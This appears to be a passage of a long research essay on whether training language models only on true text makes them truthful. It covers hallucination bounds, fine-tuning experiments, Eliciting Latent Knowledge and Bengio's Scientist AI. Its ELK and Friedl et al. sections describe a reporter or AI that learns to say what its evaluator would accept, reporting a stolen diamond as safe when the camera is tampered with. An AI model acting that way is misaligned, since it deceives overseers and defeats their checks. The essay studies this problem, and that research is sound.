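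Othello-GPT can't evaluate whether a statement is true because its vocabulary consists of 60 squares, and a move doesn't state anything. If true remarks such as "E6 is black" were added to the games, a model could use its representation of the board to predict "black" after "E6 is". If the model were then given "E6 is white" while it represented a black disc there, it could change its representation to fit the remark, or it could keep the representation and treat the remark as false.

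When a remark in the corpus conflicts with the model's picture of the board, true-only training favours correcting the picture, because the remark is always right. This practice is valuable, but it is the simple change of mind that Davidson distinguished from surprise. The model never gets practice at rejecting what it reads. A more accurate picture would not fix this, because the problem lies in how the model responds to a conflict.

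Some true remarks would require the missing comparison. To predict the last word of "The statement 'E6 is white' is false", the model would have to compare the quoted statement with its model of the board, without changing that model to match. If the corpus contained many such remarks, about every part of the board and with both verdicts, making the comparison would reduce the penalty, just as knowing the board does when predicting moves. A model that could do this for any statement would have most of what deflationists ask for. It would combine a model of the world with practice at judging statements against it, whereas the legal games gave Othello-GPT only a model of the board.

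## Whether training on true text makes answers accurate

People who disagree about whether a model trained only on true statements would understand truth mostly agree that it would be more accurate. It would very likely repeat fewer popular myths, since training would no longer reward it for repeating them. But models also state falsehoods that appear nowhere in their training text, such as that Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1911, and deleting false sentences from that text can't prevent those errors.

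### Facts with no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model would make some errors even if its training text contained none. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts about her. By contrast, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it, and a model with a map of Manhattan can follow a route that nobody described.

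Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but 20 million people's birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. If questions about birthdays follow the same distribution as the statements, how often will someone ask for one the model has never read?

We can estimate this by setting aside one statement at random and looking for the same birthday in the rest of the corpus. The search fails exactly when the person appears only once, which happens 20% of the time. So about 20% of new questions will be about people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus. This way of estimating what a sample has missed comes from Alan Turing.

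For the missing people, the model can only guess, and 364 guesses in 365 will be wrong. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that no training method can do much better while still predicting the text well. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

*s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of statements about people who appear only once, *N* is the number of statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is, which for a good predictor is close to zero. In this example, the limit is 18.0% minus *δ*. For a corpus of only 100,000 statements, the third term would be larger than *s*, and the formula would rule nothing out.

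The number of birthdays that appear only once in the corpus indicates how many others are missing from it. The model may memorise all the birthdays that appear once, so they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

This calculation already assumes a corpus with no falsehoods, so filtering them out would not change the result. A filter that deleted doubtful text without replacing it could even make answers less accurate. If two documents give a woman's birthday and the filter independently discards each with a probability of one half, there is a 25% chance that her birthday disappears from the corpus.

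Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent the kinds of facts that appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of published articles. When models invent titles, the cause must be something else, such as too little capacity to store all the real ones, and a better model design might fix the problem.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in Kalai and Vempala's framework is whatever the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The proof doesn't rely on truth in the ordinary sense, and it would apply equally to an encyclopedia of an imaginary world. If the source contains only truths, every falsehood counts as a hallucination, but so does any truth the source leaves out.

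### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general result. They show that a model that does badly at telling valid statements from errors must also do badly at producing only valid statements.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*E*| members. The training text contains only members of *V*. Half the items in a test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from *E*. The language model acts as the judge, accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejecting the rest. It can make two kinds of mistake, accepting an error or rejecting a valid statement.

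1. It can accept an error. Any particular error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's own error rate as to the judge's.
2. It can reject a valid statement. Suppose that the rejected valid statements make up a share *b* of the source, and so *b*/2 of the test. A well-calibrated model also puts about *b* of its own probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can use up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to errors.

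Together these give

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *δ* is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the source above it.

For a person whose birthday does not appear in the model's training text, there is one valid date and 364 errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the judge's error rate is 1/2. The formula then puts the model's error rate at 1 − 1/364 or more, which is at least 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

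A model can also make errors that more true text would not fix. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from the previous two. After "out of", such a model has no information about whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. A modern model may be unable to count the letters in a word because it processes text in pieces larger than letters. In ten trials in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. The related model R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and gave the correct count of one.

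### Guessing and saying "I don't know"

A model can easily avoid stating falsehoods by only copying sentences from a true corpus, or by answering every question with "I don't know". But either model would be very bad at predicting text. The copier gives every new sentence a probability of zero, which makes its penalty on that sentence infinite.

Good prediction requires calibration. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days that a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Suppose that the statements above the judge's threshold make up 90% of the source but only 80% of the model's output. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the average penalty, so training pushes *δ* towards zero. A pretrained model thus makes up birthdays because it is doing its training task well. Further training can weaken calibration, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated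 on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after training on human feedback. Kalai and Vempala see this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations.

A true-only corpus could contain true statements such as "I don't know her birthday". But people mostly write about what they know, and an obituary writer who can't find the date leaves it out. When a writer admits ignorance, the sentence describes what that writer knew. The model may have learned the date from another text, or may not have learned dates that every writer in the corpus knew.

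The way developers test models further discourages abstention. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and two models answer the same 800 correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the rest and scores 800. The second guesses the rest, gets 50 more right, and scores 850. It also gives 150 false answers, so 85% of its answers are true, compared with all 800 of the first model's. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

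They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. An answer with probability *c* of being right then earns *c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive exactly when *c* > *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). The guessing model would fall to 400 points, while the other would stay at 800.

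Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from giving false answers. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction when asking for Adam Kalai's birthday. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three chatbots without web access also failed to give the correct title and year of his dissertation. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often models make such errors, and developers have since released much stronger models.

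*Factuality on Demand* (2026) proposes training a model to take the desired confidence level as part of the question. The model should then include as many details as it can while leaving out any that fall below that level. This could make its answers more accurate without changing the pretraining corpus, though stricter settings would make them less informative.

### A corpus of invented people

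Under the theory, a model may guess, but its guesses need not be confident. To see what models do in practice, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025). Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The attributes could not be inferred from one another, and the biographies contained no mistakes.

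The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute was, such as what share of people were born in Shanghai. Then they stopped improving for a time roughly proportional to the number of people. Finally, they began to connect particular people with their attributes. To check that the models had learned the facts and not just the sentences, the researchers tested them on each person with wordings not used for that person in training.

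The researchers also tested the models on names that had never appeared in training. For an unfamiliar name, the best prediction follows the overall frequencies, so if 5% of people were born in Shanghai, the model should give Shanghai a 5% probability. Instead, the models confidently gave wrong attributes, though less confidently than for people in the training data. They began doing this at the same time as they started to learn facts about individuals.

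This overconfidence is a different problem from the one in Kalai and Vempala's proof. In their setting, unfamiliar people keep appearing in the text, so training penalises a model for being overconfident about them. Zucchet and colleagues drew all their biographies from a fixed population, so training never penalised the model for its confidence about people outside that population. Training on true text teaches a model which attributes go with the names in the text, but doesn't necessarily teach it to distinguish those names from unfamiliar ones.

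### True facts that lower accuracy

The obvious way to teach a pretrained model facts it lacks is to train it further on them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?", paired with the correct answers. They first asked the model each question many times with different worked examples. They counted a fact as unknown to the model if it never gave the right answer, which happened for 36% of the questions.

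They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of the same size but with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they did learn them, they got worse at the other questions. Test accuracy closely followed the formula

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where *k* is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and *u* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Learning an unfamiliar truth therefore did slightly more harm than learning a familiar one did good.

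The effect was strongest when every fine-tuning example was new to the model, though all the answers in the training set were true. Training until the model had learned all of the examples reduced its overall accuracy to 25.8%, compared with 37.5% when the researchers stopped early. On questions the original model had answered correctly every time, accuracy was 55.8% after the full training and 95.6% with early stopping.

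Two mechanisms may contribute to hallucination after training on new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, and that models respond to unfamiliar questions the way they learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged its stored knowledge of the old ones, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies repaired only part of the damage.

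These results count against correcting an existing model by training it on truths it doesn't know. They don't show that pretraining on true text would lower accuracy. Models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, and Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the harm just by stopping training early.

### Continued training on Wikipedia

An older experiment came closer to the original proposal. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) took a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and trained it further on Wikipedia alone. They gave the model the start of a passage and measured what share of the names in its continuation were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. The share was 52.4% before the extra training and 52.5% after.

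The problem was partly the form of the text. Training cuts articles into pieces, so a piece might refer to a senator from Illinois only as "he". Lee and colleagues added the article's title to the start of each sentence, which identified the subject without changing the facts, and the error rate fell to 34.4%.

Other changes reduced errors without any new data. Always choosing the most probable next word, instead of picking at random among the likely ones, lowered the original model's error rate to 39.9% but made its output very repetitive. A model with 530 billion parameters, trained on the original corpus, had an error rate of 33.3% even with random choices. It still mixed up facts, for example by crediting the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books.

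All of these models had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary web text, so the experiment can't show what a model trained only on Wikipedia would do. The measure is also rough, since it counts a correct name as an error if the article doesn't mention it. Still, these results suggest that in 2022, labeling the sentences was a better use of a limited budget than looking for truer ones.

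### Which falsehoods training filters out

Removing falsehoods from training data is less urgent if they have little effect on a model's answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another the errors for each type of problem followed the same false rule.

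He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of that solution and every error that could have occurred:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible error)).

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The more common method, comparing the correct solution with a single error, is misleading. If a model gives the correct solution a 50% probability and divides the rest among ten errors, the correct solution is much more probable than each error, but no more probable than all of them together. Krestnikov relied on this method in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew several of its claims after making the fairer comparison.

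| Training text | Share for the correct solution, 3.5 million parameters | Share, 86 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Half correct, half random errors | 18.6% | 59.0% |
| Half correct, half one consistent false rule | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| No false rule (a related set of problems) | 64.1% | 99.7% |

The larger model tended slightly to assign higher probability to true solutions than to ones with random errors, but it showed no such tendency when the falsehoods were consistent. The figures in the second row are just below 50% mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. The same pattern appeared in models of up to 3 billion parameters. When every "France" in Wikipedia articles was changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", the models assigned the altered articles about the same probability as the originals.

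The smallest model scored low on random errors because it was too weak to learn the mathematics and spread its probability over wrong solutions it had never read, not because it preferred the random errors. The same weakness appears in the last row, where more than a third of its probability went to errors even though its corpus contained none. Training on true text doesn't make a model accurate if the model is too small to learn from it. The calculation behind the 99.7% figure leaves out any wrong answer that isn't on the list, so the figure isn't an accuracy rate.

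Frequency strongly affected the results when errors were consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of cases, and when 80% followed it, in 90% of cases. In a related test with four random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, well above the 20% it would have given by copying frequencies.

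If other kinds of text behave the same way, the falsehoods most worth removing are the ones that agree with each other. When a hundred people misremember a date in different ways, their errors partly cancel out, but this doesn't happen when a hundred websites copy the same wrong date or textbooks all teach the same mistaken theory. Random errors still do harm, as the gap between 59.0% and 99.7% suggests, but training offsets some of it. There may even be a reason to keep a few, since the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues learned to separate true from false only when their data contained some falsehood.

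Errors repeated consistently across a corpus are the hardest to find, because anyone checking it has probably read the same textbooks as the people who wrote it. A careful medical panel in 1970 would have caught a misprinted dosage but approved every statement that stress causes ulcers.

Krestnikov's evidence comes mainly from artificial mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial models. He also found an exception when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the later steps correct. In that case, the larger model gave the truth a share of 55.6%. He has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which kinds of consistent error a model can resist.

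### Curated corpora in practice

AI companies already select their training text, but seldom by checking each statement. In 2023, Microsoft researchers popularised the phrase "textbook quality" with phi-1, a small programming model. They trained it on code that a filter had selected as instructive and on lessons written by another language model. Such a filter favours clear explanations, so it could accept a well-written lesson on an outdated theory and reject a true but confusing forum post. It may help more by making facts easier to learn, as Lee and colleagues' article titles did, than by removing errors.

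Elon Musk planned to have Grok rewrite its own training corpus. In a post on June 20, 2025, he complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data (Ngo 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*).

The plan also had Grok add missing information, a task in which a language model would probably make things up. If no source gives a person's birthday, Grok can only guess it. The guess would look like any other statement in the rewritten corpus, and the next model would learn it as a fact.

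Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, gives some idea of what such a corpus might contain. In January 2026 the video maker Nuseir Yassin said that its 10,000-word article about him was 95% accurate but described him as divorced, when he had never married, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?*. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. Grok stopped updating articles in April 2026 and later resumed, according to a Russian news report, Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*.

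Its articles also have a consistent slant. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of the Democrats. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, the author seemed more conservative when the politician was more conservative, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Posztos concludes that Grokipedia exaggerates the distance between the parties rather than favouring one of them.

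An article can lean one way through its choice of true statements, so this doesn't show that any particular sentence is false. It also doesn't show that Wikipedia has the balance right. But a model can easily learn a slant this regular, and deleting false sentences would leave it in place.

It is unclear whether xAI ever retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. By August 2026, Musk was describing a different source of training data. He told employees of SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, that Grok would learn from the company's internal data, including their own work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). Engineering records may contain many facts that the public internet lacks. Learning them could make a model more accurate about rockets because it would guess less often, even if nobody removed any errors from its training data.

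## Whether true examples teach truth or only what the source would say

A model that correctly answers every question its training text covers may have learned to say what is true, or it may have learned to say what the people who wrote the text would say. These two rules give different answers only where the writers would be wrong. A text without errors contains no such cases, so both rules fit it perfectly.

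### Two rules that fit the same text

Suppose a shelf of medical textbooks from 1970 answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 9,900 of them right. One of the 100 mistakes is the claim that stress and acid cause most stomach ulcers. Suppose also that the case reports in the same books contain enough evidence for a careful reader to correct all 100. One model follows the rule "say what is true" and gives the true answer a probability of 0.99. Another follows the rule "say what the textbooks say" and gives the textbook answer a probability of 0.99. Each model's penalty is about 0.01 when the text contains the answer it favoured and about 4.61 when the text contains the other one.

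| Training text | Total penalty for "say what is true" | Total penalty for "say what the textbooks say" |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 textbook answers | 560.0 | 100.5 |
| The 100 false answers deleted | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| The 100 false answers replaced by true ones | 100.5 | 560.0 |

Ordinary text, errors included, pushes a model towards saying what the textbooks say rather than what is true. Deleting the errors removes that push but doesn't create one towards the truth. Both rules would fit another million true answers equally well, as long as the textbooks would have given the same answers. Someone who thought beforehand that the model had a one in five chance of learning "say what is true" should still think so after it gets all 9,900 answers right.

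Replacing the false answers with true ones does separate the rule "say what is true" from the rule "say what the textbooks would say", but someone has to know the true answers. Other true writing on the subject may not supply them, since a passage about the symptoms of ulcers may not mention their cause. If an expert supplies the hundred right answers, the text also fits the rule "say what the textbooks would say once this expert had corrected them", which gives false answers wherever the expert would be wrong. The problem disappears only if the source would never be wrong about anything, because then saying what is true and saying what the source would say always give the same answer.

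Children learn the word "true" largely from statements that their parents accept, yet few of them conclude that it means "accepted by my parents". They also see their parents make mistakes, such as looking for the keys in the wrong drawer, and hear them take things back. The argument therefore leaves open whether a language model can learn to say what is true, but it does show that true examples alone can't determine whether the model learns this or only what its source would say. Anyone who expects true-only training to teach truth has to explain what else would determine it.

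The variety of authors in a real corpus might make "say what is true" a simpler rule to learn than imitating each author. The authors would be wrong about different things, so a model that imitated them would have to learn a separate set of mistakes for each, while a single set of facts would serve for all. Variety helps much less when the authors share a mistake, as they did about ulcers, because "say what everyone would say" is also a simple rule.

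Reports of past errors might also help, since they show that authors can be wrong. But the rule "say what the writer would say" still fits these reports, because every writer in a true-only corpus, including the writer of such a report, is right when speaking in their own voice.

### The reporter and the camera

The best-known version of this problem comes from AI safety research. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Planning software then searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks good whatever really happened. To predict the picture, the model may have to represent the tampering, so in some sense it "knows" something the people watching do not. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the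 model to report such knowledge.

Suppose the camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. The developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases, in which a person watching the video can tell what happened. The reporter might become a "direct translator", which infers from the predictor's state what happened to the diamond and reports it. Or it might become a "human simulator", which infers what the video will show and answers as a person watching it would. Both get every training question right. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake one, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator that it is safe.

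The developers can't fix this by adding the right answers for such cases, because these are the cases that fool them.

They also can't rely on the direct translator being the simpler of the two. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend more sensitively on the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn that reward without translating anything, by working out which situations are consistent with what the person saw and using the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick one. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state, but not because of what had happened to the diamond. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

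### Honest and truthful answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically. Their main example is an AI that receives a weather report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers can reward correct answers about the measurements, but they can't directly check answers about sunshine, which nobody measured. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. Sunshine is a latent variable, meaning one the developers don't observe.

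Let *Y* be whatever the question is about. The answer *y* is truthful exactly when *Y* = *y*. It is honest exactly when the AI considers no other answer more probable:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | observations) for every possible answer *y*′,

where the probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world. Suppose that the AI gives sunshine a probability of 0.7. If it answers "sunny" and the day was in fact cloudy, the answer is honest but not truthful. If it answers "cloudy" because it expects the developers to think so, the answer is truthful by luck and dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call these probabilities beliefs in an everyday sense, without claiming that the AI has a mind.

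An honest answer can be false because the speaker has bad information or because the speaker misjudges good information. For example, a football referee may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, he makes a wrong call, but he could not do better with the information he has. Another referee may have linesmen who are always right, but ignore them because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. His information is good enough, but his false belief leads him to make wrong calls.

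Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, both causes of error disappear for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. Its best guess is then always correct, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. Rewarding truth therefore seems like a good way to produce honesty. This can work even when the AI's information is imperfect. For example, if an infallible video review checks every call after the match, a referee who wants to be right as often as possible should always give his best guess.

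### Why perfect feedback isn't enough

Now suppose that the developers always used the weather station's anemometer to check answers about wind. It worked throughout training, so an honest AI and an AI that had learned to match the developers' check behaved identically. If the anemometer then jams and shows no wind while the other measurements suggest a storm, the honest AI will answer that it is windy, and the other will answer that there is no wind.

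Friedl and colleagues' proof generalises this case.

1. Define one goal as giving the answer that the observations make most probable, and another as giving the answer that the evaluator will accept.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best for both goals there.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator does make mistakes. There the best answers for the two goals differ.
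4. An AI that always pursues the goal of matching the evaluator therefore does perfectly in training, but gives dishonest answers in that situation.
5. If the training method is indifferent between AIs that do perfectly in training, it may produce this one.

They conclude that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect.

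Imperfect feedback can be worse. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, the AI does best by repeating them. Under some technical conditions, every fully capable AI will then simulate the evaluator. Likewise, in the first row of the table, the textbooks' errors favoured the model that copied them. Random mistakes do less harm because the AI can't predict them. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that a questioner who makes mistakes teaches the AI what the questioner believes, but even one who makes none gives it no reason to prefer the truth to the questioner's opinion.

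The theorem concerns feedback on answers, but its reasoning also applies to a true-only corpus if the text takes the place of the evaluator. Training rewards the model for matching text that is always true, but the people who wrote it would still have been wrong about some things it doesn't cover.

### What "certain" leaves open

According to the theorem, training *may* produce an AI that simulates its evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, which could be 99% or one in a billion, or how much difference it would make. If an AI simulates experts who would be wrong about one new question in a thousand, it will mislead people about those questions and answer the rest as an honest, equally well-informed AI would.

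Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Their theorem assumes an indifferent method, which is already close to assuming its conclusion. In practice, training reaches some solutions more easily than others, even when their penalties are equal. If someone could show that it reliably reaches honest ones, the method would no longer be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply to it, even though the developers had relied only on behaviour. So the theorem is narrower than their claim about every method that depends only on behaviour. But it is enough to show that perfect answers in training are not, by themselves, evidence that a model has learned to be honest.

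They also assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about ulcers means the same thing to both. If an AI's concepts differed greatly from ours, it might not be clear what an honest answer to such a question would be.

### Keeping "A wrote X" apart from "X"

The most developed answer to the problem is to change the content of the training text. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build what he calls the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind it. The core of the system is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

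Before training, software would rewrite the raw text so that every record takes one of two forms. The factual form is for direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record of which source said what, and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website explains gravity by saying that the earth constantly accelerates upwards, so the rewritten record would state that the website said this in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting epistemic contextualization.

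The statement "A wrote X" can be true when X is false. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who really did write that the sun revolves around the earth. Rewriting ordinary text in this form therefore produces a corpus of true statements without deleting anyone's mistakes. Bengio (2025) called this a "truthification pipeline" in a talk about the project, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. It also works for text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", which becomes a record that somebody said "Hello!"

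Contextualization is another way to train only on true statements. The original thought experiment requires someone to judge every assertion in the corpus, while contextualization only requires picking out the few that are certain enough to state as fact. But it depends on correct attributions. If a forged letter is recorded as "Einstein wrote X", the corpus contains a false statement. "A letter signed with Einstein's name said X" would be safer, but it gives the model less information about how far to trust X.

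### Inferring whether X is true

Rewriting the text this way would, by itself, only make the model good at predicting who says what, so the design adds a variable for the truth of X. Whenever the model tries to explain why A wrote X, it must consider X being true as a possible explanation and assign that a probability, without being given the answer. A component called the Explainer proposes other hidden variables that might help, such as A's motives, and the predictor estimates their probabilities too. Training rewards the system for finding explanations that account for all the records together.

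Suppose that ten websites state X. Before reading them, the model gives X even odds of being true, and each site is twice as likely to state X if it is true than if it is false. If the ten sites checked X independently, the odds that it is true rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 2 to 1. How strongly the websites' agreement supports X depends heavily on why they state it, so the records include sources and dates. An ordinary language model that reads the same ten pages just becomes more likely to repeat X.

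Fornasiere and colleagues imagine people flooding the internet with claims that the earth is flat. A model trained on contextualized records of those claims would mainly learn more about the people who wrote them. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that the better explanation in such a case is that these people are a group who share false beliefs. That explanation also fits the rest of the model's training data about the planet.

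Users then put their questions in the factual form, asking for the probability of X itself rather than what somebody would say about X. With the 1970 textbooks, the two rules competed to determine a single answer. Here the model can confidently predict that a 1970 textbook blames stress for ulcers, while giving a low probability to stress being the main cause. It also practices reading a claim and judging it false, which a corpus of plain true assertions doesn't require.

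Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest if its answers are close to the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and the data by the rules of probability. Its answers must not depend on their possible effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are misleading or its starting assumptions are poor.

### What gives "X" its meaning

The original problem returns as a question about what statements in the factual form represent in the model. In subjects such as history and psychology, nearly all the records would be communication acts. The model would have a hidden variable labelled "Stress causes most ulcers", but the label does not guarantee that the variable stands for the fact. It could stand for "Doctors accept that stress causes most ulcers", which would explain what doctors wrote at least as well, since people write what they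 believe, whether or not it is true.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training will favour facts over records of what people said, because facts explain more. A single fact about a chemical can account for what people in many countries wrote about it over many decades. A model that used only people's statements would have to explain each context separately. Facts also constrain one another, whereas it can be true that two people made contradictory statements.

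They add that the same words state a fact and appear in reports of what people said about it. A variable that stood for something other than that fact would have to fit all the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions that involve those words, and would probably fail somewhere. They call this semantic anchoring.

This is a good argument where measurements bear on the question. Records of which patients carried the bacteria, and of who recovered after antibiotics, would fit the facts about ulcers much better than the opinions of doctors in 1970. The argument is weaker where people's statements are almost the only evidence, as with what a dead politician privately intended. Bengio and colleagues present these points as assumptions that need testing, and say that the model should be uncertain or decline to answer where the anchoring is weak. But if the variable had come to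 stand for what experts accept, the model would give a confident answer about what experts accept instead of what is true.

In his 2025 talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out such a drift in meaning, though he had arguments against it. He suggested testing whether the system interprets its hidden variables as an ordinary language model would.

The records in the factual form raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A person or program has to choose them and will sometimes choose wrongly. If those mistakes follow a pattern, the model could learn "X is what the software would record as a fact" instead of "X is true". Using the factual form sparingly reduces the number of mistakes, but also gives the model fewer examples to learn what the form means.

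### Whether the impossibility result applies

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI, even though it isn't an agent with goals. They make this claim in a single sentence about an earlier version of the proposal and don't prove it separately. The two sides overlap, since Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

Whether they are right again depends on whether the training objective favors a model that matches the Bayesian posterior over one that simulates the people behind the records. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that is lowest only when the model matches the posterior on every question, including questions that no record answers. A simulator whose answers differed from the posterior on any question would not reach that minimum. The theorem would not apply to such an objective, because it assumes that training favors neither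 model.

But the posterior depends on both the records and the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. One prior could treat the hidden variable as the cause of ulcers, and another could treat it as what doctors accept about the cause. Both could fit every record equally well and still lead to different answers about ulcers. The prior, rather than the training method, would then determine whether the model learns the truth or what the source would say. That may be progress, because designers can try to choose a good prior, whereas nobody chooses which rule an ordinary model learns. In practice, though, a neural network would have to learn what the words mean from the same records.

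Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and they accept that a network might represent things it can't put into words. In a 2025 talk, Bengio made a more limited claim: the system may say it is unsure even when it knows the answer, but people can trust it when it is confident.

The paper makes this precise by defining a failure as, for example, the predictor giving a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. It proves that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior, and the result follows from that in a few lines. The guarantee also compares the predictor with the posterior, not with the facts, so a confident answer could meet this standard and still be false if all the evidence pointed the wrong way.

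Part of the design comes close to the thought that one's own view could be wrong. The predictor can assign probabilities to statements such as "The posterior probability of X is between 0.90 and 0.95". The data determine whether this statement is true, even when X remains uncertain, but working out the answer may take more computation than the predictor has. If the predictor gives X a probability of 0.92 but gives this statement a probability of only 0.6, those probabilities allow for an error in its estimate of X. They only allow for an error in calculating the posterior, though, and X could be false even if the estimate matched the posterior exactly.

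### From requirements to a working system

Bengio and colleagues say what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and many ordinary sentences would be hard to classify. A table in a scientific paper might count as a set of measurements, or only as a claim that the measurements were made. In his talk, Bengio listed claims in scientific papers among the things to treat as communication acts. A strict policy of this kind would keep errors out of the factual form. But if it left little there except proofs and program outputs, the model would learn the form mostly from mathematics and computing, and people would use it to ask about medicine and politics. Requiring the model to give every reported claim a probability is partly meant to solve this, because the model must then use the factual form in every subject.

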